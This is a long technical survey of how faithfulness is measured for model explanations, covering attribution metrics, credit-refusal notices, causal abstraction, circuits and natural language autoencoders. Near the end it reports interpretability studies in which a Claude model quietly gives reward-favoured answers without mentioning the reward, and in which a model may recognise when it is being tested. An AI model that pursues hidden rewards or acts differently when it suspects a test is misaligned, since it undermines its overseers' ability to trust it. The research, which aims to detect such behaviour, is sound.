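### Infidelity

Most fidelity measures for single predictions rest on the same idea of changing the input and watching the score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions about such changes. Let $\phi$ be the attribution and *I* a change to the input, so that the altered input is *x* − *I*. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by $\phi^\top I$, each feature's change multiplied by its attribution and added up. Infidelity is the expected squared gap between this and the fall that actually occurs:

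$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose an attribution for a refused applicant gives 0.7 to postcode, 0.2 to income and 0.1 to age. Researchers test it by resetting one feature at a time to a typical value, with the features coded so that each reset is a change of 1. The attribution implies that the score will fall by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If it actually falls by 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0 and 0.01. Their average, about 0.017, is the infidelity, and a lower value means a more faithful attribution.

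An attribution's infidelity depends on which changes researchers choose to make to the input. Suppose a score rises by 1 if an applicant has both a short credit history and a nearly exhausted credit card, while either alone adds nothing. For an applicant with both, resetting either feature lowers the score by 1, so if researchers reset one at a time, the attribution with zero infidelity gives 1 to each. If they reset both together, the score still falls by only 1, but this attribution predicts a fall of 2. Giving each feature one half would correctly predict the fall of 1, but would be wrong when only one feature is reset.

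Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known attribution methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. The gradient, which is the slope of the score in each feature, is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which records how much the score drops when each feature alone is set to zero, is best for exactly those changes. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be switched on, is best for a particular random mixture of feature groups. A method can therefore have low infidelity simply because its testers made the same kind of changes as its designers.

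Infidelity is a very weak test when every feature is reset at once to a single baseline. Any attribution whose numbers add up to the total change in score then has zero infidelity, even one that attributes the whole change to age in a model that ignores age. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to produce the right sum pass such a test trivially.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

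DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for rationales, along with seven text data sets to test them on. Comprehensiveness is how far the score drops when the rationale *R* is removed, and sufficiency is how far it drops when only the rationale is kept:

$$\text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's output depended on the words the explanation picked out. Confusingly, low sufficiency is also good, because it means those words alone were enough to keep the score up.

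An example with assumed numbers shows how the two can conflict. A model that scores texts for positive sentiment gives 1.0 to "not only good", 0.2 to "not good", 0.5 to "not only", 0.5 to "only" and 0.9 to "good". One explanation highlights "only" and another highlights "good".

| Rationale | Text without it | Comprehensiveness | Text with nothing else | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only" | "not good" (0.2) | 0.8 | "only" (0.5) | 0.5 |
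| "good" | "not only" (0.5) | 0.5 | "good" (0.9) | 0.1 |

"Only" is the better rationale when measured by comprehensiveness, and "good" is better when measured by sufficiency. Both results are valid because "good" carries the positive sentiment and scores high by itself, while "only" keeps "not" from reversing that sentiment.

DeYoung and colleagues grade an attribution in this way by treating its top-scoring words as a rationale. In their basic version, the rationale has as many words as human annotators marked on average in that data set, so the measure of fidelity to the model depends partly on a human standard. For their main results, they instead average the scores for rationales made from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. This average is one form of the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

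"ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models" compared attention weights, gradients, LIME and randomly assigned scores. On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.437 and 0.081. So the measure usually distinguishes a reasonable method from random scoring.

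But the two measures conflict here as well. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven data sets, while attention beat gradients on sufficiency on five of them. The margins on sufficiency are small, between 0.009 and 0.015, and on one of those five, the fact-checking set FEVER, attention did no better than random scores. Still, a researcher who reported only one measure could have named either method the winner, depending on which measure they chose. DeYoung and colleagues consider how to measure faithfulness an open question and do not favor any one measure.

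### Scores from different models

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend on how the model combines its features, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate with models small enough to check by hand. Two linear models take four yes-or-no features, all of them "yes" for the input in question. Their weights are

- 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model
- 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second

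Both models output 1.0. For linear models like these, the list of weights is the exact attribution, so both explanations are fully accurate. Removing the first model's features one at a time, starting with the largest weight, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. The second model's drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The second explanation looks more faithful only because its model relies on fewer features.

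Redundancy has a similar effect. If a model needs only one of two features, removing the first changes nothing, so no ordering of the features can give high comprehensiveness. Edin and colleagues found one language model whose best possible score averaged 0.3 and another whose best averaged 0.8 on the same data. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They counted eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores between models.

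To fix this, they rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could reach for that model and input. Both linear models then get a perfect 1. Finding those limits exactly means trying every ordering, and a 12-word text already has 479 million, so for longer texts they search for approximate limits. For a single input and model, the rescaling can't change which of two explanations scores better, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between "only" and "good".

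### Eight measures in one form

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write measures of this kind in a single form:

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\big]$$

The designer of a measure has to choose three parts. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule $\ell$ assesses each comparison by how strongly the model's response supports the explanation. The operation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness makes only one comparison, between the original text and the text without the rationale, and assesses it by the drop in the model's score. Since there is only one assessment, the average is equal to that drop.

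They rewrite eight existing measures like this without altering how any of them ranks explanations, and sort them into three families.

| Family | Measure | Change to the input | What counts in the explanation's favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | any chosen perturbation | the attribution predicts the score change |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | reset random sets of features | sets with more attribution cause larger drops |
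| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | remove the rationale | the score drops |
| Dependence | AOPC | disturb the top-ranked features step by step | the score drops early |
| Dependence | PGI (prediction gap on important features) | add noise to the top-ranked features | the score moves, up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | keep only the rationale | the score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion AUC | restore a blurred image, top-ranked pixels first | the score recovers early |
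| Retained support and invariance | PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | add noise to everything else | the score does not move |

Measures in the same family can still give different results. Doubling every number in an attribution leaves faithfulness correlation unchanged but can make the infidelity score much worse, because it also doubles the score changes that the attribution predicts. Naming a feature that was holding the score down, such as long, steady employment in a model that scores the risk of default, raises PGI, which uses the absolute size of a change, but lowers comprehensiveness, which counts the direction of the change.

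Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same explanations differently. They use an invented model with four features that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and always use the two features with the highest attributions as the rationale.

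| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution lists the four drops exactly, so it has zero infidelity, but its top two features alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this model, so the low score can't be explained by some features working against the rest.

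### Different claims or bad measures?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because an explanation alone doesn't specify what is being claimed. Fidelity is a kind of accuracy, so it can't be checked until the claim is known. A highlighted word could mean that the output depends on that word or that the word is enough to produce the output. A list of attributions could be a forecast of score changes, a ranking, or a way of picking out the top few features. Each measure tests one of these readings, and the general requirement that explanations be faithful doesn't determine which one to test.

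They contrast this with the idea that the measures are imperfect gauges of a single quantity, in which case better measurement would make them converge. That idea is wrong for the four-feature model, where every number is exact and the rankings still conflict. The "not only good" example also supports their view, since anyone who states in full what each rationale is supposed to mean can accept both.

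Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, argue that current fidelity measures are unreliable. They trained decision trees to compute a number from images of simple shapes. Because a tree is readable, they could write down what they considered perfect explanations. Each consisted of the pixels the tree checks on its way to an answer, weighted by a standard measure of how well each check sorts the training data. They then tested four fidelity measures on these explanations, reasoning that a good measure would give a perfect score, but none did. Two correlation measures averaged 0.79 and 0.78 where they expected 1, region perturbation (a form of AOPC) averaged 0.22, and infidelity averaged 6.0 where they expected 0.

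This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answer key assumes that every feature on the decision path is a reason for the output. For example, a tree might split on income first and then, on both branches, refuse anyone with a flagged postcode. The key would list a refused applicant's income as a reason because it is on the path. But a different income would have led to the same refusal, so a measure based on changing the input and observing the output should give income no weight. Infidelity also tests the weights as predictions of score changes, which they are not. And an AOPC of 1 is often unattainable. The exact attribution of Edin and colleagues' first linear model, for example, gets 0.75.

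Their second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, replaced the black backgrounds with textured ones. The two correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.49, and average infidelity rose to about 86 million, while region perturbation hardly changed. They attribute this to the altered images, since a blacked-out pixel looks strange on a textured background but not on a black one. However, they trained a separate tree for each set of images, so the backgrounds may not be the only cause.

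The argument from unstated claims also has limits. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's scores, and Shanklin and colleagues infer from this that researchers share one standard of accuracy. But their form admits only measures that use the model's scores and nothing else, so the agreement follows from how the measures were selected. Researchers who want an explanation to match the model's internal computation may hold a different idea of fidelity. The form also admits silly measures. Comprehensiveness with its sign reversed satisfies every formal condition, though it would rank highest the rationale whose removal raises the score most. Shanklin and colleagues accept that someone still has to justify the choices behind a measure.

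It seems most reasonable to accept their account of why comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree, but not as a defense of a measure that poorly captures what it is meant to measure. Comparing raw AOPC scores between models is a mistake regardless of what the explanation was meant to show.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to credit refusals, where the choice of claim has consequences. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The law therefore requires fidelity, but it doesn't prescribe a method for picking the reasons.

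Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. Shapley values then divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this ranks notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would.

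In their example, four factors can raise the log-odds of default. A short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use contains an error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to look for it.

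Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different verdicts on this notice. Together the four factors add 9.5 to the log-odds.

| Reasons named | Average Shapley share | Drop if the applicant corrects both (comprehensiveness) | Drop if only these two remain (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Missed payments, credit use | 2.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

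The Shapley notice also has the best sufficiency, because its two factors alone come closest to producing the refusal. But the applicant would gain more from correcting the pair in the second row. Which notice is more faithful depends on whether "principal reasons" means the factors that account for most of the score or the factors whose correction would lower it most.

The purpose of the notices helps answer this question but doesn't settle it. Congress wanted them to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their position and catch errors, and the second aim favors reasons that applicants can act on. Shanklin and colleagues warn against simply ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so such a ranking would give neither factor any weight. Comprehensiveness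 avoids this problem by judging the notice as a whole, but in the example it leads to a notice that names credit use and leaves out credit history, even though the two contribute equally and the rule forbids omitting a principal reason.

The choice of reference profile is clearer in this setting. A notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. The official interpretation lists this kind of comparison as one acceptable method. The Wells Fargo procedure allows it, but the proposal's example uses a profile at the favorable 75th percentile on every predictor. With that profile, the bank could cite income as a reason for refusing an applicant whose income was high enough for approval.

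### Inputs unlike anything in training

All of these measures depend on the model's scores for altered inputs, many of which are unlike anything in its training data. In the sentiment example, the one-word text "only" scores 0.5. The model may treat the word as neutral, or it may give middling scores to any one-word fragment because it learned from whole sentences. The sufficiency is 0.5 in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

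The resulting errors can be large. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that standard removal tests sometimes scored completely random explanations higher than explanations that matched the known answer. Black patches may lower a model's score wherever they are placed, because they make the image unusual. Removal tests can also err in the opposite direction. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that many models have a catch-all class for inputs that fit no other class. An example from that class usually stays in it when parts are removed, so the test wrongly indicates that those parts didn't matter.

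One early remedy was ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. It deletes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model has been trained on data with deletions, so they are no longer unlike its training data. But deletions can still reveal the label, because a model can learn to recognize a bird from the outline of the deleted pixels. Retraining for every explanation method also takes a lot of compute.

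A more basic objection is that retraining measures what the data contain, when the question is how the original model uses them. In the loan example, the bank's model uses only the postcode and is right about 90 applicants out of 100. If the postcode is deleted, a retrained model that finds the best remaining predictor will use missed payments and be right about all 100. If missed payments are deleted instead, the retrained model can use the postcode and stay at 90. Judged by the fall in accuracy, the postcode looks less important than missed payments, which the original model never used.

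Zheng and colleagues make a smaller change. They fine-tune a copy of the model once, on inputs with random parts missing, and use it to test every explanation. Because no explanation guides these deletions, they can't leak what an explanation method has found. During the test, the researchers never delete a larger share of the input than was removed in fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning removed up to 10% of the words and a 100-word text has a 20-word rationale, they delete 10 of those 20 words at random and average the results over many draws.

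To check this, they added increasing amounts of random noise to good explanation methods, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their measure recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did on images, text and time series. This is good evidence that the measure detects added noise, but detecting noise is easier than separating two methods that are wrong in different ways. The copy also differs somewhat from the model being explained, although it should be much closer to that model than a retrained one would be.

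Other researchers leave the model alone and make the altered inputs more natural. Edin and colleagues replace words with the mask marker that stood in for hidden words when models such as BERT were trained. GPT-2 has no mask marker, so they had to use its end-of-text marker instead. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the video without the content in question and compares the effect with that of deleting an equal number of items at random. Generated replacements risk restoring what was removed. For example, a program that fills the gap in "not only ___" might well put "good" back.

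*ICE* (2026) assumes that every way of removing text produces its own distortions, so it tests each explanation both by deleting words and by replacing them with words from other examples, after filtering out words that give away the label. It also reports confidence intervals. If an explanation looks faithful under one method but not the other, the result may be due to the removal method. Agreement between the two is more reassuring, though both still produce odd text.

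The most thorough solution is to train the model on the altered inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered those changes. Unlike most other definitions, this one specifies the comparisons and the permitted error, but only the people who train a model can meet its second condition. Someone auditing a lender's existing model has to find realistic replacement values instead, for example by taking them from real applicants and changing related features together, so that no altered application combines a one-year credit history with a ten-year-old loan.

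## When does an explanation describe the mechanism and not only the outputs?

All the measures so far compare an explanation with a model's outputs, on original or altered inputs. But two models can compute the same output for every possible input by different steps. Comparing inputs and outputs then cannot show which model an explanation describes.

### Two programs, one set of decisions

Suppose the bank's model is one of two programs. The direct program looks up the applicant's postcode and refuses the applicant if the postcode is flagged. The override program first stores *m* = 1 if the applicant has missed a payment. It then stores *d* = 1 if the payment record and the postcode imply different decisions. It refuses the applicant if exactly one of *m* and *d* is 1.

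| Missed payment | Flagged postcode | *m* | *d* | Decision of both programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | approve |
| yes | no | 1 | 1 | approve |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | refuse |

The four rows cover every possible applicant, so the programs also agree in the second city and on any made-up applicant. Measures that delete or change features therefore give both programs identical scores. The postcode rule predicts the outputs of both programs perfectly, but it describes the steps of only the direct program.

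Anyone who wants to repair the model needs to know which program it runs. If an engineer holds *d* at 0, the override program refuses exactly the applicants with a missed payment, which makes it right about all 100. The direct program has no part like that, and removing its postcode lookup makes it approve everyone.

An explanation has *output fidelity* if it correctly gives the model's outputs. It has *mechanism fidelity* if the model goes through the intermediate steps that the explanation describes. Researchers can test mechanism fidelity only when the explanation describes such steps, and "the model refuses people for their postcode" doesn't describe any.

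### Swapping internal values

A testable claim consists of a simple algorithm and a matching, which pairs each step of the algorithm with a part of the network. The part is often a group of neurons, the units whose numerical values (activations) feed into later layers. An interchange intervention tests the pairing by moving a value from one run of the network to another:

1. Run the network on one applicant, the donor, and record the value of the matched part.
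2. Run the network on a second applicant, the base, but overwrite that part with the donor's value and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two final outputs agree.

Ben has missed a payment and Carla has not, but the model refuses both because both have flagged postcodes. If a certain part of the model stores the postcode flag, replacing its value in Ben's run with the value from Carla's should change nothing. If the part stores *d* instead, the swap combines Carla's *d* = 1 with Ben's *m* = 1, and the model approves Ben. That approval would refute the claim that the part stores the flag, which no test on the outputs alone could do.

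The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts. If *u* is the part of the network, *v* the matching step of the algorithm *A*, *b* the base and *c* the donor, then

$$\text{IIA}=\Pr_{b,c}\big[f_{u\leftarrow u(c)}(b)=A_{v\leftarrow v(c)}(b)\big]$$

where the arrow means "overwrite with". The 100 applicants form 10,000 ordered pairs, counting each applicant's pairing with themselves. The mistaken claim about the postcode flag gets 5,000 of these right, namely the pairs in which both people have the same payment record. So the postcode rule has perfect output fidelity for the override program, but as a claim about this part it scores 50%, no better than a coin toss.

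An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if the two can be matched so that interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. In practice, researchers usually intervene only with values that some input produces (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*).

A step of the algorithm may also be spread over many neurons. To find it, researchers recombine a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates, swap some of those, and convert the result back. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns the recombination from examples, adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The researchers then measure accuracy on new examples. The original method allows only linear recombinations, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old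 ones.

Researchers have also intervened on large language models by replacing one concept with another. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the state to find the capital. The researchers had identified the features with a second, more readable model trained to imitate Claude, but the changed answer came from Claude itself, so the test would probably have failed if the imitation were badly wrong.

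### Circuits

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly does a particular task. In 2022 Wang and colleagues described one in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". They judged the circuit by three criteria. Let *Q* be average performance on the task, *N* the whole network and *C* the circuit, and let ∖*K* mean that researchers have switched off a set of parts *K*.

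- *Faithfulness*: the circuit does the task about as well as the network, so $Q(C)\approx Q(N)$.
- *Completeness*: the two stay close when researchers switch off the same parts in both, so $Q(C\setminus K)\approx Q(N\setminus K)$ for every set *K* of the circuit's parts.
- *Minimality*: every part *v* of the circuit matters, so there is some set *K* of its other parts for which $Q(C\setminus K)$ and $Q(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))$ clearly differ.

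Suppose a network contains two copies of the postcode lookup, and either copy is enough for a refusal. A circuit with only one copy is faithful but incomplete, because if researchers switch that copy off, the network still refuses the same people but the circuit refuses nobody. A circuit with both copies is complete. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the minimality test lets researchers switch off other parts first. Once one copy is off, removing the other stops the refusals. A part that reads the applicant's age and never affects the decision fails the test whatever else is off.

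Faithfulness in this sense is only output fidelity, measured for a piece of the network instead of a surrogate. Testing completeness reveals more about the mechanism but takes a lot of computation. A circuit with 20 parts has over a million subsets, so in larger circuits researchers can test only a sample of them.

All three criteria also depend on how researchers switch off parts of the network. Suppose a network adds two internal numbers and refuses an applicant if the total is above 2.5. The first number is 1 for a flagged postcode and 0 otherwise. The second is 2 for everybody. The proposed circuit includes only the first number. If researchers set the second number to zero, the total never exceeds 1, so the circuit approves everyone and agrees with the network on only 50 of the 100 applicants. If they set it to its average, 2, the circuit agrees on all 100.

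Zeroing tests whether the circuit can do the task on its own, and averaging tests whether it contains everything that distinguishes one applicant from another. Both tests are reasonable, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. An average can also be a value that no real input produces, which recreates the problem of unnatural inputs inside the network. Borrowing a value from another input avoids this for a single part, but several borrowed values may still form a combination that never occurs.

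### Many mechanisms can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether tests like these single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to try nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is also the last step of the override program.

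They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with all other parts removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit.

They also started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates in different ways, and searched the network for places where interchange interventions came out as the algorithm predicted every time. They found 159 such matchings, including some for each algorithm.

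Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one matching, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

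The circuit counts are high partly because the test is lenient. A circuit that makes no errors is faithful but may be incomplete, and any network with redundant parts will contain many faithful circuits. Méloux and colleagues also count one algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network with spare neurons may run it twice. Their result for the two different algorithms is harder to dismiss, because each algorithm correctly predicted the outcome of every swap.

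One could reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, and point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. The reply works for the engineer at the bank if all the surviving explanations imply the same repair. If one implies that holding a certain part at 0 will fix the model and another implies that it won't, the engineer can try it and discard the explanation that was wrong.

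Those who do want a unique explanation need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, since that would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. They suggest requiring a causal justification for every part that an explanation leaves out, which is close to completeness. They acknowledge that their networks are tiny compared with a language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

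### Matchings that do the computing

Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that if researchers may recombine a layer's activations in any reversible way, however complicated, they can match practically any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, and every swap will give the output the algorithm predicts. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that every output is reachable from some setting of each layer's activations.

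The loan model can illustrate the trick if its decisions depend only on postcode but its activations still carry the payment record. One number in the activations, *M*, is 1 for a missed payment, and another, *P*, is 1 for a flagged postcode. The later layers do not use *M*. We can relabel the pair (*M*, *P*) as (*m*, *d*), where *m* equals *M*, and *d* is 1 if *M* and *P* differ. The relabeling is reversible because *m* and *d* together determine *P*.

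To give Ben Carla's *d*, a researcher converts Ben's activations (1, 1) into the new labels (1, 0), changes the second number to 1, and converts back. This gives *M* = 1 and *P* = 0, so the network approves Ben, as the override algorithm predicts. The algorithm's predictions are correct for every pair of applicants. The network therefore counts as implementing the override program with 100% accuracy, even though the relabeling, and not the network, compares the payment record with the postcode. No linear recombination of *M* and *P* could produce this result.

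Sutter and colleagues also found such matchings in practice. Using the sentence-completion task with the two names, they tried to match Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task. Yet a non-linear matching reached 100% interchange accuracy in models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. With linear matchings, the 410-million-parameter model came close to 100% only once it was fully trained.

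In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs were of the same kind, with the inputs equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear matchings were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear matchings were nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent evidence about where the network performs the computation therefore depended on the kind of matching. One other algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy with both kinds, so in practice some algorithms still fail the test. The researchers suspect that even their non-linear matchings weren't flexible enough for it.

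Requiring linear matchings would rule out most of these empty successes. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests they don't always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

The theorem proves only that a perfect matching exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call such a matching a form of extreme overfitting. Testing on new inputs isn't enough to guard against this, because their learned matchings still scored 100% on held-out data when the models were untrained. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is more informative, because that copy has learned nothing about the task. If the matching scores just as well there, the algorithm must be coming from the matching.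 By this standard, the linear result for the name task is informative, since accuracy rose as the model learned. Researchers who report interchange accuracy should state what kind of matching they allowed and how well it did on an untrained copy.

### Descriptions in plain English

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in English, without needing a proposed algorithm or a matching. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds them from two copies of the language model being explained. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of activations from one layer of the model and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.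 The fraction of variance explained measures this accuracy. It is the $R^2$ that researchers use for surrogates, applied to a whole list of numbers. For three Claude models, it ended up between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic, which developed the method, scores descriptions this way because there is no answer key for what an activation encodes.

A description can score well on reconstruction without being readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text that leads up to each activation. They then penalize the verbalizer for drifting from that style. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on what the words mean.

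#### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims: the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only insofar as the new words changed the reconstruction. An intervention could distinguish the second claim from its replacement, because the two imply different effects on the model's behavior.

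They are right about the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on it alone. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Descriptions of the model's activations at the end of that line suggested that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote a description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, most often ending the line with "mouse" or "house".

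In another experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, but under the system prompt even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalized, then steered the model in the same way. It gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. Unlike the mouse edit, this edit didn't contain the new answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the result as evidence that the descriptions had captured the model's belief about the reward.

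Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice. But the activation could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in each case. This is another example of the non-uniqueness problem, except that the competing explanations are English descriptions instead of logic gates.

The researchers also checked the descriptions against other evidence. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged tool had returned 492, the descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that. A separate analysis of its internal features supported this. When early versions of the model answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data in which someone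 had translated the prompts into English but left the answers untranslated.

#### False claims

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading, at a rate that stays about the same throughout training. They are more reliable about themes than about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes and to treat the descriptions as hypotheses.

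They also deleted individual claims from the descriptions to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims damaged it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this pattern even if the score rewarded closeness to the right activation rather than truth, since true claims would usually be the closest. Both trends were noisy, and every deleted claim was about the text and not the model's reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about explanations of mechanism.

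#### Does the model know it is being tested?

Descriptions of activations would be most useful for learning things that don't appear in a model's output, such as whether it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for mentions of such suspicion in descriptions of activations at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They compared safety tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from suspicion, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The number of responses with such mentions changed as expected each time, even where the model hardly ever expressed suspicion in its output.

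These results are good evidence that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. It is less clear whether this is a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld note that a state that registers artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond similarly. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A state that represents the topic of testing would explain those two flags at least as well as a suspicion of being tested would.

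Šekrst and Geld conclude that independent checks are missing where people need them most, since nobody can look up what a deployed model believes or whether it has a hidden goal. This seems too pessimistic given their own proposal, which is to edit the part of a description about what the activation does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behavior with what the edited description predicts. This test requires a prediction about behavior but no record of the model's beliefs. It will not always separate rival descriptions, as the reward experiment showed, but it can refute some of them.

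### How far complete accounts have come

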